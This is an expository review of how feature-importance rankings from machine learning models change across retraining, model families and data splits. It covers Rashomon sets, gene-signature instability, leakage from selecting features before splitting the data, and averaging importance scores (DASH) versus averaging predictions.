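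All 21 models ranked concentration first. The average Spearman correlation between models was 0.584, and top-3 agreement was 0.778. But with only four features, any two top-3 lists must share at least two. If every model had ranked concentration first and put the other three features in random order, the expected correlation would be 0.60 and the expected top-3 agreement would be 0.778. By these measures, the models agreed on concentration but ranked the other three features no more consistently than chance.

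The published means and standard deviations of the ranks determine how often each feature took each place:

| Feature | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concentration | 21 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Flow rate | 0 | 10 | 3 | 8 |
| Voltage | 0 | 9 | 3 | 9 |
| Distance | 0 | 2 | 15 | 4 |

Most models ranked distance third, with flow rate and voltage second and fourth in either order. An analyst using a single model could therefore have reported flow rate as either the second most important feature or the least important. Mahdian and colleagues class distance as moderately stable because its rank varies less, but a feature that consistently ranks third out of four is not necessarily important.

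The models' rankings agreed more within the tree family than across families, and least between linear models and networks. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of model family either, because the models also differed in accuracy and in how their SHAP values were computed. The best tree ensembles explained nearly 90% of the variance in cross-validation, while the linear models did only moderately well and the networks were worse and less stable. The researchers used TreeSHAP for the trees and Kernel SHAP for everything else. All the models ranked concentration first despite these differences, which makes that result more convincing. It also fits the physics, since concentration determines how thick the solution is and how strongly it resists stretching.

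### Keeping only the near-best models

A fairer comparison would first exclude any family that predicts clearly worse. Ewald, Binder and colleagues (2026), in *CASHomon Sets*, extend the Rashomon set to do this. The name comes from CASH, short for "combined algorithm selection and hyperparameter optimization". Hyperparameters are settings that the analyst chooses before training, such as the depth of the trees or the number of hidden units. If $\mathcal{H}_m$ contains the models that family $m$ produces on a dataset under all its settings, the CASHomon set is

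$$\{f \in \mathcal{H}_1 \cup \dots \cup \mathcal{H}_M : L(f) \le (1+\epsilon)L(f^*)\}$$

where $f^*$ is the best model from any family. Ewald and colleagues set $\epsilon$ to 0.05. A family whose best model has an error more than 5% above the overall best contributes nothing.

Training a model for every combination of settings would take too long, so their search method works as follows:

1. It draws 8,000 random settings for each family and trains models with a few of them.
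2. From the measured errors, it predicts the error of each untried setting, with a margin of uncertainty.
3. It next tries the setting that would most reduce the uncertainty about two things: the lowest error, and which settings come within 5% of it.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until the computing budget runs out.

The table shows how many near-best models the search found for seven of the nine tasks. The linear models are elastic nets, and support vector machines (SVMs) base their predictions on a selected subset of the training rows.

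| Task | Elastic net | Single trees | XGBoost | Neural networks | SVMs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 234 | 0 | 0 | 130 | 0 |
| Bike sharing | 0 | 0 | 346 | 0 | 0 |
| Car evaluation | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| German Credit | 61 | 0 | 154 | 7 | 135 |
| FICO credit risk | 33 | 10 | 288 | 2 | 6 |
| COMPAS, yes-or-no features | 22 | 52 | 178 | 66 | 20 |
| Simulated product | 0 | 0 | 0 | 328 | 17 |

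For three of the nine tasks, all the near-best models came from one family. Disagreement with other families can be discounted on these tasks because their models predict worse. In the simulated task, the outcome is $X_4 + X_5 + X_4X_5$ plus a little noise, and no linear or tree model came within 5% of the best. A strong interaction like this one increases the disagreement between a linear model and a network, but it also makes the linear model too inaccurate to count as an alternative.

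On the other tasks, the near-best models came from several families. Ewald and colleagues calculated permutation importance for each of these models and divided each model's scores by its highest, so the leading feature scores 1. On COMPAS with binary features, the distribution of scores differed between families. They then compared this mixed set with a Rashomon set of only small decision trees. One feature about prior offences had an importance near 0 or near 1 in most of the small trees, but between 0.25 and 0.6 in most models in the mixed set.

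Feature importance differed even between models of the same family. Among the small trees, the importance of two columns about prior offences ranged from 0 to 1. The columns overlap in meaning, so a tree can use one in place of the other. Ewald and colleagues present these results as plots, without average ranks or top-k overlaps for each family, so the size of the family effect remains unknown.

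The sets also miss some disagreement within families. In an example with two correlated features and 30 rows, changing the elastic net's settings gave only a small part of the linear models with near-best error, because no setting produces the others on that dataset. The number of models from each family also depends on the ranges of settings searched, so having 178 XGBoost models and 22 elastic nets does not make XGBoost's ranking eight times as credible.

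Including weak models can exaggerate the disagreement. On Monk 2, a small logic puzzle, some of the small trees predicted worse than a constant, and some features had negative importance, meaning that shuffling them improved the predictions. The near-best networks for the same task made no errors, and their importance scores agreed.

### Automated searches across families

Automated machine learning (AutoML) software trains many models and normally returns the best. Woźnica, Rogalska and colleagues (2026), in *Equally Good, Yet Different*, examined the near-best models that two such programs, AutoGluon and H2O, produced on 28 datasets. They were concerned about "x-hacking", which means choosing a model because its explanation is convenient. Their measure of this risk uses top-k lists:

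$$\text{XHack} = 1 - \max_f \frac{\text{near-best models with feature } f \text{ in their top } k}{\text{all near-best models}}$$

If the most widely shared feature appears in the top-k lists of 40% of the models, the score is 0.6. A score of 0 means that at least one feature is in every list.

AutoGluon's near-best models came from a range of algorithms, including random forests and three kinds of boosting, while most of H2O's came from one boosting algorithm. Despite their greater variety, AutoGluon's models had disagreement scores close to 0 on most datasets at small tolerances, and H2O's scores were clearly higher. Woźnica and colleagues conclude that H2O users face a greater risk of x-hacking.

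The comparison is weak evidence about model families. Memory limits forced the researchers to cap H2O at 20 models. They used permutation importance for all of AutoGluon's models but scored H2O's neural networks by their weights. These networks made up 12.4% of H2O's near-best models at a tolerance of 1% and 29.9% at 15%, so the difference in scoring affects more of the set as the tolerance widens. AutoGluon's settings also included bagging, which averages models trained on different samples and may have stabilised their rankings.

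A score of 0 also does not rule out manipulating the explanation, although Woźnica and colleagues say it does. The 21 electrospinning models would score 0 for every $k$, because concentration always ranks first. An analyst could still choose one of them to argue that flow rate ranks second, or another to argue that it ranks last.

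## What unstable rankings do to feature-selection claims

An unstable top-k list undermines only some of the conclusions an analyst might base on it. If two equally accurate models rank different features first, a claim about one of the models can still be true, but a claim about the outcome needs more support than either ranking provides. Feature-selection claims fall into four kinds, which need different evidence.

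| Claim | What defeats it | What would support it |
|---|---|---|
| This model relies on these features | The list changes when the analyst rescores the same model | Repeated scoring, and tests that replace the features' values in that model |
| These features suffice for prediction | A model with only these features predicts poorly on new rows | Good accuracy on rows that played no part in choosing the features |
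| The analyst can drop the other features | Accuracy falls without them | A comparison of full and reduced models over many splits |
| These features drive the outcome | The list changes with the seed, split, architecture or model family | An experiment, or a study design that rules out other explanations |

A different ranking after retraining does not contradict a claim about which features one trained model relies on. It also does not refute a claim that the features on a list are enough for prediction, because several lists may be enough.

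Dropping the other features is riskier, because a short list can predict well and still lose some accuracy. A low rank is poor evidence that a feature is dispensable, and testing one column at a time can also mislead. In the earlier table with height in both inches and centimetres, dropping either column alone loses nothing, but dropping both loses the information. The analyst therefore has to retrain with all the unwanted features removed together, and decide in advance how large a loss of accuracy is acceptable, since a small test set may not reveal a real loss.

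The claim that features drive the outcome is causal. A list that changes from model to model cannot identify the drivers, and even a stable list does not show that its features are causes. A barometer reading might rank first in every model that predicts rain, but moving the needle by hand would not change the weather.

### Many short lists predict equally well

Good accuracy from a selected subset does not show that the top-ranked features are the ones that determine the outcome. Suppose a table has 50 features in five groups of ten near-duplicates, and the outcome depends on one feature from each group. Any list with one feature per group predicts the outcome almost perfectly. There are 100,000 such lists, and two picked at random have an average of 0.5 features in common.

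Correlated features can replace each other without being duplicates. In the earlier example of two features with a correlation of 0.95, either one alone explains 97.5% of the outcome's variance. The multi-omics networks of Claborne and colleagues likewise produced different lists that predicted about equally well.

Breast cancer researchers met this problem in the early 2000s, when several groups published lists of genes whose activity in a tumour predicted the course of the disease. Ein-Dor, Kela and colleagues pointed out in *Outcome signature genes in breast cancer* (2005) how little these lists overlapped. One list of 456 genes and another of 231 shared 17, while two random lists of those sizes from the same 10,000 genes would share about 11. Another pair of published lists shared only two genes.

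The original studies had used different patients and technologies, which might have explained the mismatch. Ein-Dor and colleagues therefore reanalysed a single dataset, varying which patients they used to select genes. The selected genes still depended strongly on the choice of patients, and the same analysis could have produced many equally predictive lists. In a conference abstract, Kela, Ein-Dor and Getz (2005) gave three reasons for this instability: many genes correlate with survival, the correlations differ little in strength, and they fluctuate strongly between subsets of patients. Ein-Dor, Zuk and Domany calculated that breast cancer studies would need several thousand patients for two gene lists to typically overlap by 50%.

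Predictions can agree at smaller sample sizes than feature lists do. Kim (2009), in *Effects of sample size on robustness and prediction accuracy*, combined eight breast cancer datasets with 1,372 samples in total. Gene lists developed independently from 600 samples overlapped by 17% on average, but predicted outcomes agreed up to 95% of the time with 300 samples. Some of that agreement may be due to chance, since two rules that each label a random 80% of patients as low-risk would agree 68% of the time.

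Different genes can also reflect the same biological process. According to *Pathway analysis reveals functional convergence of gene expression profiles in breast cancer*, a 70-gene list and the wound-response signature had only two genes in common. But both contained unusually many genes from 142 of the same gene sets, which earlier research had linked to particular biological conditions. A claim about a shared process may therefore hold when a claim about particular genes does not, although in the multi-omics study the top gene functions also tended to differ between runs.

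*Most Random Gene Expression Signatures Are Significantly Associated with Breast Cancer Outcome* compared each of 47 published gene signatures with 1,000 random gene sets of the same size. It confirmed that 42 of the 47 were associated with patients' outcomes, but 11 had a weaker association than the median random set, and only 18 had a stronger one than 95% of the random sets. When many columns carry some information about the outcome, predicting it better than chance is no evidence for a particular list. The list should be compared with random lists of the same length.

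*Interpretation of microarray data in cancer* (Michiels, Koscielny and Hill, 2007) separates two objectives: finding genes that differ between tumours and developing a rule to predict prognosis. The overlap figures are a problem mainly for the first, because a rule can be useful to doctors even if its genes are a largely arbitrary choice among many that would have worked.

### A repeatable ranking that misled

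*Benchmarking Machine-Learning Classifiers for Neoantigen Immunogenicity Prediction* shows that a ranking can be repeatable and still mislead. Its models predicted whether peptides, here short protein fragments that carry tumour mutations, trigger an immune response. Such predictions help researchers choose the contents of a personalised cancer vaccine. Of the 199 peptides in the study, 129 triggered a response.

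Each peptide had seven features. Four described its length and the position of the mutation. The other three were the tumour type (16 values), the HLA allele (31 values) and the source gene (173 values). The HLA allele is the variant of the molecule that displays the peptide to immune cells.

The study trained twelve types of model. Apart from a nearest-neighbour method, which did worse, their balanced accuracy ranged from 0.70 to 0.76. But they disagreed completely about the most important feature:

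| Models | Gene's share of SHAP importance | HLA's share |
|---|---|---|
| Three linear models, an MLP and an SVM | 69–82% | 8–14% |
| Six tree models | 0–4% | 37–60% |
| Nearest neighbours | 20% | 23% |

The way the models represent genes explains much of the split. After one-hot encoding, 153 of the 173 gene columns each identify a single peptide, so a linear model can use a gene's weight to push that peptide's prediction towards its known outcome. The study calculated SHAP values on the same 199 peptides it had used to train the models, so this memorised information counted as importance.

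The tree models' low scores for the gene partly reflect their settings, so they don't necessarily show that the gene was uninformative. The single decision tree required at least five peptides in each final group, and only one gene, TP53, had that many. The LightGBM model required ten, which ruled out every gene.

To test whether the gene's high share was justified, the study shuffled the gene, HLA and tumour labels among the peptides, which kept the number of categories but broke their link to the outcome. It then retrained each model and recalculated the SHAP values, five times in all.

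In the three linear models and the MLP, HLA's real share was 0.98 to 1.04 times its share after shuffling, so a meaningless column ranked just as highly. The SVM's ratio was 1.45, but the study drew no conclusion from it because the shuffled runs varied implausibly little. In the tree models, the ratio was 2.3 to 4.3.

The control shuffled all three categorical columns together. Since shares must add up to 100%, the gene may have kept its share partly because HLA and tumour type had also lost their information. Shuffling only the gene and comparing the SHAP values themselves would be a cleaner test.

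Retraining with fewer features provides separate evidence. The table shows the balanced accuracy on held-out peptides, averaged over the twelve models.

| Features | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|
| All seven | 0.719 |
| All except gene | 0.714 |
| All except gene and HLA | 0.629 |
| HLA only | 0.686 |

Dropping the gene made little difference on average, as expected, since most held-out peptides come from genes the model has never seen. Dropping HLA as well made all twelve models less accurate. HLA alone was nearly as accurate as the full set, but adding the tumour type and the four length and position features improved eleven of the twelve models.

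All twelve models used the same five test folds, each with about 14 peptides that triggered no response, so these results are less certain than if each model had been tested on different data. The score of the most accurate model, a linear one, fell from 0.760 to 0.713 without the gene. The standard deviation between folds was 0.10, so the drop could be noise or a small real loss. The study did not remove each feature in turn, and it removed HLA only after removing the gene.

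The same linear model shows that the shuffling control can miss a useful feature. None of its seven features, including HLA, had a clearly higher share than after shuffling, yet removing HLA from the set without the gene lowered the model's accuracy from 0.713 to 0.649. The shuffling control and the removal test work best together.

SHAP correctly showed that the linear models and the MLP relied on the gene for the peptides they had trained on, although the study describes the gene ranking as a failure of SHAP. It would be a mistake, however, to conclude from the ranking that the gene helps to predict the response to new peptides or drives that response.

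Checking stability would not have exposed this mistake. The gene's share stayed about the same even when its labels were random, so retraining with new seeds would probably have ranked it first every time. P-NET's scores were likewise repeatable even for shuffled outcomes. In both cases, the analyst has to break the link between the features and the outcome to see how much importance the features receive without it.

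### What published stability checks leave untested

Four applied papers illustrate how researchers check their rankings. *Development of an Interpretable QSAR Model for Predicting Coagulation Factor XIIa Inhibitors* (Kaya and Emre, 2026) used 583 molecular measurements to predict how strongly compounds block a blood-clotting enzyme. *Unraveling immune-inflammation-aging network interactions* (Kang, Bi and colleagues, 2026) predicted which of 480 shingles patients would develop lasting pain. *Resting-State Magnetoencephalography Functional Connectivity in Cervical Spondylotic Myelopathy* (Zhao, Miao and colleagues, 2026) used 112 measures of brain activity to distinguish 31 patients with a spinal cord disorder from 32 healthy people. *Explainable artificial intelligence models using SHAP enhanced CatBoost* (Ebinezer and Krishna, 2026) predicted fraud in 4,000 synthetic insurance claims.

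| Paper | What changed | Agreement | What stayed the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaya and Emre | Compounds scored | Spearman 0.99 | The trained model |
| Kaya and Emre | 100 bootstrap samples | Spearman 0.51 | The model family |
| Kang and colleagues | 100 random splits | Importance scores typically varied by 2.6% | The model family and the eight features |
| Zhao and colleagues | Five training folds | Jaccard 0.36 | The selection method |
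| Ebinezer and Krishna | Five folds | Spearman 0.90 to 0.93 | The source of the data |

Kaya and Emre's results show that how stable a ranking appears depends heavily on the check. The correlation of 0.99 between the rankings on training and test compounds only means that one model uses its features similarly on both groups. Under bootstrap resampling, the correlation fell to 0.51, and the top ten shared 55% of their features on average. Resampling only the compounds to be scored would be unlikely to lower the correlation that far, so the drop probably comes from refitting the model. A second model, which classified compounds as active or inactive, showed the same pattern, with correlations of 0.99 and 0.43.

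Even the bootstrap did not test other model families. Before tuning, two other tree ensembles, Extra Trees and XGBoost, had slightly higher average accuracy than the gradient boosting model Kaya and Emre chose. The feature rankings from those two models might have differed further.

In the shingles study, Kang and colleagues reduced 29 candidate features to eight, which was the least stable step, before measuring how much the importance of those eight varied in XGBoost models. They describe age, the lymphocyte count and the ratio of neutrophils to lymphocytes (two types of white blood cell) as the most influential and stable predictors. But when they tested the selection step, they found only moderate to low stability for four of the eight features, including that ratio. A selected feature can therefore have a steady importance score even if it was selected by chance.

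The handling of missing values also affected the ranking. When Kang and colleagues used only the 415 patients with complete data, the neutrophil ratio fell from second place to fourth, and the AUC fell from 0.919 to 0.657. They attribute the drop to selection bias, because most of the 65 excluded patients did not develop lasting pain. However, those patients appear in only 21% of the pairs that determine the AUC. Even if the model had ordered all those pairs correctly, including them would raise the AUC only from 0.657 to about 0.73. The imputation or some other difference must therefore have changed the predictions for the remaining patients, so the high AUC is weak support for the list.

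Zhao and colleagues tested the selection step more directly by repeating it in every training fold. Seven features appeared in all five folds, and twelve in at least four. The average Jaccard similarity of 0.36 may understate the agreement because each fold could keep 10, 20, 30 or 40 features. A list of 10 and a list of 40 have a similarity of only 0.25 even when the longer list contains the whole shorter one. The index by Nogueira and colleagues would handle the different lengths better. The final SHAP ranking came from one model trained on all the data, and repeating the selection did not test the order of features in that ranking.

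The insurance result is the hardest to interpret. Ebinezer and Krishna trained three types of model but reported only one set of five correlations, with no comparison between the types. They also reported AUCs for the same models of about 0.98 in one table and 0.66 to 0.70 in another. High agreement between folds means little if the models barely predict the outcome. Since Ebinezer and Krishna assigned the fraud labels by a known rule, comparing the rankings with that rule would be a better test.

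None of these checks compares the chosen model's ranking with rankings from other model families of similar accuracy. They can support a claim that one training procedure produces similar rankings on similar data, but a claim about what drives the outcome would need much more evidence.

### Selecting features before splitting the data

If an analyst selects features using all the rows before splitting the data, the selection depends partly on the test rows, so the test will make the selected features look better than they are.

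Suppose a table has 100 rows, a random yes-or-no outcome and 1,000 columns of noise:

1. The analyst calculates each column's correlation with the outcome on all 100 rows and keeps the ten strongest. By chance, these correlations have an average size of about 0.29.
2. The analyst divides the rows into five folds, trains on four and tests on the fifth.
3. The chance correlations also appear in the test fold, because its rows helped to select the columns. A model that adds up the ten columns with the appropriate signs reaches an AUC of about 0.91.

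On new data the AUC would be 0.50. Cross-validation does not reveal the error because it repeats the training but not the selection. If the analyst instead selects ten columns within each set of four folds, the correlations disappear in the fifth fold and the AUC is close to 0.50.

The shingles study has a partial version of this problem. Kang and colleagues selected their eight features on a random 70% of the patients to prevent leakage. But they cross-validated the models on all 480 patients, so about 70% of the patients in each test fold had already influenced the selection. The bias should be much smaller than in the example because they chose from 29 features, not 1,000. If all 29 were noise, the same calculation would give an AUC of roughly 0.60. This problem alone cannot explain an AUC of 0.919, but the test was not independent of the feature selection.

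Early selection also makes rankings look more stable. Once the analyst has fixed eight features, every later model has the same top eight, even if the models would have produced very different lists from all 29. To test a feature-selection claim, the analyst has to repeat the whole procedure on each training set, including any step that uses the outcome to filter features, fill in missing values or choose the length of the list.

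### When the ranking only has to describe one model

A reasonable reply to these criticisms is that many rankings serve only to debug a model already in use. An engineer who wants to know why a lender's model refuses certain applicants needs to know which features that model relies on, not whether another model would rely on them too. Kaya and Emre similarly say that a high SHAP rank shows a feature's influence within the fitted model, but not that the property controls the enzyme's activity.

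A ranking that would be misleading as science can still help an engineer debug a model. The high share for the source gene in the neoantigen study is a warning that the linear models had memorised individual peptides. If the freight models had included freight cost, which nearly reveals the transport mode, a high rank for that column would have exposed the problem even if no other model used it.

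The ranking still has to be stable when the engineer rescores the model, and the scoring method has to suit the question. A low rank also does not prove that the model ignores the information in a feature, because another column may supply it. In the income data, for example, the relationship column could supply information about sex.

The conclusion applies only until the next retraining. If the engineer removes a problematic feature and retrains, the new model may rely on a correlated substitute, so the engineer has to score the new model before concluding the problem is gone.

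## Averaging over many trained models

When retraining reorders the features, an analyst can train many models and average either their importance scores or their predictions. The two methods can give different rankings.

To average the scores:

1. Train $M$ models with different seeds, training samples or both.
2. Score every feature in each model.
3. Average each feature's $M$ scores, and rank the features by the result.

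To average the predictions:

1. Train the $M$ models in the same way.
2. Build a combined model whose prediction for each row is the average of the $M$ predictions.
3. Score the features of the combined model.

### Why the two rankings can differ

Suppose four features are each independently −1 or 1 with equal probability, and the outcome is $3x_1 + 0.4x_2$ plus random noise. Two models learn this relationship, but each also fits a chance pattern in $x_3$ and $x_4$, in opposite directions:

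$$f_A = 3x_1 + 0.4x_2 + x_3x_4, \qquad f_B = 3x_1 + 0.4x_2 - x_3x_4$$

SHAP splits the credit for the product equally between $x_3$ and $x_4$, so each has a mean absolute SHAP value of 0.5 in both models. The products cancel in the combined model.

| Feature | Average of the two models' scores | Score in the combined model |
|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | 3 | 3 |
| $x_2$ | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| $x_3$ | 0.5 | 0 |
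| $x_4$ | 0.5 | 0 |

Feature $x_2$ ranks last by the averaged scores but second in the combined model. The difference comes from taking absolute values before averaging across models. If the analyst instead averages each row's signed SHAP values across models and then takes absolute values, the result equals the combined model's score, as long as every model uses the same background rows.

### DASH and the number of models it needs

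Caraker and colleagues propose a method called DASH (Diversified Aggregation of SHAP). *The Attribution Impossibility* defines a feature's DASH score as its mean absolute SHAP value, averaged over $M$ independently trained models. The method doesn't change the deployed model.

The number of models needed depends on how close two features are. Let the gap between their scores have mean $\Delta$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ from one model to the next. The average gap over $M$ independent models still has mean $\Delta$, but its standard deviation falls to $\sigma/\sqrt{M}$. If it is normally distributed, it has the wrong sign with probability

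$$\Phi\left(-\frac{\Delta\sqrt{M}}{\sigma}\right)$$

To keep this at or below 5%, $\Delta\sqrt{M}/\sigma$ must be at least 1.645. Squaring and rearranging gives

$$M \ge 2.71\,\frac{\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}$$

For $\Delta/\sigma = 0.5$, this is 10.8, so the analyst needs 11 models.

| Δ/σ | One model has the wrong order | Models needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 3 |
| 0.5 | 31% | 11 |
| 0.25 | 40% | 44 |
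| 0.1 | 46% | 271 |

The 5% is the probability that one average has the wrong order, although Caraker and colleagues describe it as a flip rate. Two separate averages, each over 11 models, would disagree about 9% of the time. Reducing that to 5% takes 16 models per average.

The formula needs values for $\Delta$ and $\sigma$, which Caraker and colleagues suggest estimating from five pilot models. Five is too few for close pairs. If the true ratio $\Delta/\sigma$ is 0.5, the standard error of the estimated gap is almost as large as the gap itself. The formula then gives 4 models if the estimate is one standard error too high, and about 970 if it is one standard error too low.

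Averaging over more models cannot rank two features that are truly tied. When $\Delta$ is zero, the average gap between them is as likely to be positive as negative, however many models are used. Adding models shrinks the gap, but the gaps from two separate sets of models still have opposite signs half the time. Software will rank one feature above the other anyway, because two computed averages are almost never exactly equal.

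In the breast cancer data, Caraker and colleagues estimate a ratio of about 0.15 for worst perimeter and worst area, so about 120 models are needed. They measured a flip rate for this pair of 45% with both single models and averages of ten, and 30% with averages of 25. The rate fell to zero with averages of 50, but they had trained only 50 models, so every such average presumably contained the same ones. By their formula, two averages, each over 50 newly trained models, would rank the two features differently about a quarter of the time.

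Averaging worked better in their simulations. At a correlation of 0.9, averaging 25 models cut the flip rate for correlated pairs from 18.7% to 3.7%. Repeatedly resampling the rows used to score a single model made no difference, as expected, because it reduces only scoring noise. Truly tied features would still have flipped 50% of the time after averaging, so most of these pairs must have differed in average importance, perhaps only by chance in the training data.

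### What the optimality claim assumes

Caraker and colleagues claim that no unbiased method orders features more reliably than DASH when both use the same number of models. The proof assumes that the models are drawn independently from one training procedure. A method is "unbiased" if the score it gives a feature equals, on average, the feature's expected score in one such model. That expected score may differ from the feature's importance in the population.

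The proof also relies on the Cramér–Rao bound, a lower limit on the variance of unbiased estimates, in a form that holds for normally distributed scores. For other distributions, the mean may not be the best choice. The median needs 57% more models than the mean to be equally precise when scores are normal, but only about half as many as the mean when they follow a Laplace distribution, which has heavier tails.

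Another part of the claim is that DASH gives interchangeable features exactly equal scores. This requires a balanced ensemble, in which each of these features dominates in the same number of models. With two features and the 25 models the paper recommends, exact balance is impossible because 25 is odd.

### Results for top-5 lists

In their first-mover paper, Caraker and colleagues tested a more elaborate version of DASH. This version trains 200 XGBoost models with random settings, discards those with clearly worse errors, selects up to 30 that use the features differently, and averages their SHAP values. They compared it with a single tuned model and with a plain average of 30 models that differed only in their seeds.

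At a correlation of 0.9, the average overlap between top-5 lists from repeated runs was about 0.55 for the single model, 0.86 for the full version and 0.92 for the plain average. The difference between the last two was not statistically significant, so most of the benefit seems to come from averaging independent models rather than choosing them carefully.

This was a favourable test for a top-5 list. The five most important features formed one correlated group, and each was a third more important than any feature outside the group, so the cut-off fell at a real gap in importance. A top-3 list would have split this group of equally important features.

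On the breast cancer data, the Spearman correlation between repeated runs rose from 0.38 for the single model to 0.86 for the plain average and 0.93 for the full version. All the runs used the same data split, so these figures leave out variation from the training sample.

In another simulation, Caraker and colleagues crossed seven datasets with seven model seeds and compared how much the importance scores varied due to each. Relative to the single model, DASH reduced the variation due to the model seed by 86%, but the variation due to the data by only 31%. Averaging can therefore make a ranking highly repeatable on one dataset without making it much more likely to hold in a new sample.

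### The case for averaging predictions

Paillard, Reyero Lobo and colleagues (2026), in *Aggregate Models, Not Explanations*, argue that averaging scores leaves the main source of error in place. Their argument concerns a model's excess error, meaning how much worse it predicts than the best possible model. LOCO compares a model trained on all the features with one trained without feature $j$, so the error in its score is

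$$\hat\psi_j - \psi_j = \mathcal{E}_{-j} - \mathcal{E} + \text{sampling noise}$$

where $\mathcal{E}$ is the excess error of the full model and $\mathcal{E}_{-j}$ that of the reduced one. Averaging the scores of many models averages their excess errors but does not shrink them. Averaging the predictions does, because the squared error of a combined model is never higher than the average squared error of its members.

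In the four-feature example, $f_A$ and $f_B$ each have an excess error of 1 because they fit the chance pattern. Without $x_3$, neither model can fit that pattern, so the excess error drops to zero and LOCO gives $x_3$ a score of −1. Averaging the two scores still gives −1, while the combined model gives the correct value, 0.

For squared error, Paillard and colleagues derive how much combining the models helps. If the outputs of $M$ models have a correlation of $r$ with each other, combining them multiplies the error in the LOCO score by

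$$r + \frac{1-r}{M}$$

Averaging ten models whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 would reduce the error to 55% of its original size. Averaging would not reduce it at all if the models all made the same mistakes. The derivation ignores sampling noise and assumes that dropping a feature does not change the systematic error that the models share.

The argument also applies to SAGE, which divides a model's accuracy among the features, but it is much weaker for permutation importance. Permutation importance compares one model's error on intact and shuffled data, so the excess error largely cancels. In the example, shuffling $x_3$ does not change either model's error, and both procedures give $x_3$ a score of zero. For integrated gradients, Paillard and colleagues prove that averaging the signed scores gives the same result as scoring the combined model.

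They tested the theory on three simulated nonlinear functions with 20 features, many of them irrelevant. The models were random forests and MLPs with hidden layers of 64, 32 and 8 units. With 512 rows and 100 repetitions, the combined model gave more accurate LOCO and SAGE scores and separated relevant from irrelevant features better. The advantage was larger when each model had its own bootstrap sample than when only the seed changed. In the seed-only case, MLPs benefited more than forests, as expected if starting weights affect networks more than random splits affect trees.

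With TabICL, a tabular foundation model, combining ten models again made the LOCO scores more accurate but hardly improved feature selection, because both procedures already separated the relevant features almost perfectly. For permutation importance, the combined model predicted much better, but its importance scores were barely more accurate.

For both LOCO and SAGE, the combined model also produced more stable rankings than averaging the scores did, with higher Spearman correlations across cross-validation folds. These correlations do not measure how often the top-k lists changed. In one MLP experiment, averaging sometimes reduced the scores' variance more than the combined model did, but the averaged scores were further from the true values overall.

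In the first of two tests on real data, the researchers classified breast cancer subtypes in 572 patients from the activity of 50 genes. Ten were known driver genes, and the researchers shuffled the values of the other 40 between patients to make them uninformative. The combined model ranked more of the ten drivers near the top, for both MLPs and logistic regression. Shuffling also removed the other genes' correlations with the drivers, so the test lacked the strongly correlated substitutes that make real gene lists unstable.

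The second test predicted body mass index from blood proteins in 46,382 people. An ensemble of ten boosted models explained 62% of the variance, compared with an average of 54% for its members. The ensemble gave clear importance to two proteins with known links to insulin and body fat, but when the proteins' scores were averaged across the members, they were hardly distinguishable from zero. The members' settings varied widely, and the researchers did not report removing weak models. Some of the ensemble's advantage may therefore come from compensating for poor models that DASH's filter would have discarded.

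### What each procedure estimates

Caraker and colleagues reject the advice, which they attribute to Paillard and colleagues, to explain one large ensemble. In their experiment, rankings from boosted models (Spearman correlation 0.956 with 2,000 trees and 0.938 with about 15,000) were less stable than those from averages of independent models (0.977). But boosting fits each tree to the errors of the earlier ones, whereas Paillard and colleagues combine independently trained models. The experiment is therefore evidence against relying on one very large boosted model, but not against averaging predictions.

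The two positions are also closer than they seem. The first-mover paper's version of DASH averages signed SHAP values row by row, unlike the definition in *The Attribution Impossibility*. When the models share background rows, this is the same as scoring one model that averages their predictions. DASH's good results in that paper are therefore stronger evidence for averaging predictions than for averaging absolute scores.

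Averaging absolute scores estimates how much a typical model from the training procedure relies on each feature. In the four-feature example, the right answer for $x_3$ is 0.5, because both models rely on it. Scoring the combined model shows what remains after the models' individual mistakes cancel. With LOCO or SAGE, this comes closer to population importance, which is zero for $x_3$. The combined model is therefore better for making claims about the outcome, while averaging the scores is better for estimating what the next retrained model will probably rely on.

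### Earlier methods for neural networks

*Parameter Averaging for Feature Ranking* (Uçar and Hajiramezanali, 2022) introduced an earlier method, XTab, which trains several networks from different seeds. Each network contains a small "mask" network that assigns a weight to every feature. XTab averages the parameters of these masks to form one global mask, then ranks the features by their average mask weight.

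In a test on simulated data with ten features, three of which mattered, XTab put those three in the right order in all ten runs, while TabNet, another network that learns feature masks, did so in four. The comparison gives XTab an advantage, because each of its rankings drew on several trained masks, while each TabNet ranking came from one network.

Averaging weights can destroy what the networks have learned. Suppose one network computes $[x_1]_+ - [x_2]_+$ with two hidden units, and another computes the same function with the units swapped. After averaging, both units receive $(x_1+x_2)/2$ with output weight zero, so the averaged network always predicts zero. Uçar and Hajiramezanali found that the global mask could have a higher loss than a single mask and still rank features more consistently. The method worked less well with five hidden layers, and when features are correlated, they recommend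 using it to select features rather than rank them.

*Ensembling improves stability and power of feature selection for deep learning models* (2022) averaged importance scores from networks with different settings and from different points in training, rather than relying on the network with the lowest validation error.

### When the average describes no model

The main objection to averaging is that the result may not describe any model in use. Suppose smoking scores 30 and hypertension 10 in half of the models, and the scores are reversed in the other half. Both features average 20, which wrongly suggests that each model relies on them equally.

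Averaging can also rank two features in the opposite order from most of the models. If smoking scores 2 points higher than hypertension in six of ten models and 10 points lower in the other four, hypertension is ahead by 2.8 points on average. The ensemble-size formula uses only the mean and standard deviation of the gap, so the analyst has to look at the individual scores to detect either problem.

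This matters most when someone has to explain a particular decision. Caraker and colleagues simulated a lender with 25 boosted models and 6,602 refused applicants. For 43% of these applicants, the main reason for refusal depended on which model the lender used. DASH gave every applicant one stable reason, and the researchers recommend it for the notices that US lenders must send. But if the lender used only one of the models, that model's decision may have depended mainly on a different feature, in which case the notice would give the wrong reason. For debugging a deployed model, Caraker and colleagues recommend reporting that model's own SHAP values with a warning about instability.

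Deploying the combined model avoids this problem, since its scores then describe the model that makes the decisions, but the lender would have to run every model in it for each application.

### Cost and the limits of one model family

In the first-mover paper's simulations, the full version of DASH took about 140 seconds per run, compared with 44 for choosing the best of 30 tuned models. The plain average of 30 models took longer than full DASH, at 234 seconds, because full DASH usually kept only about 12 models to score.

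Neural networks can take far longer. In the study by Hwang and colleagues, scoring 9,000 borrowers with Kernel SHAP took about 24 hours for one network, so 11 networks would take about 11 days. A combined model saves no time, because each of its predictions requires all 11 networks. Scoring a few hundred rows is often enough for a global ranking and shortens both procedures. LOCO needs a new set of models for each feature in addition to the original set, so ten models and 20 features require 210 training runs.

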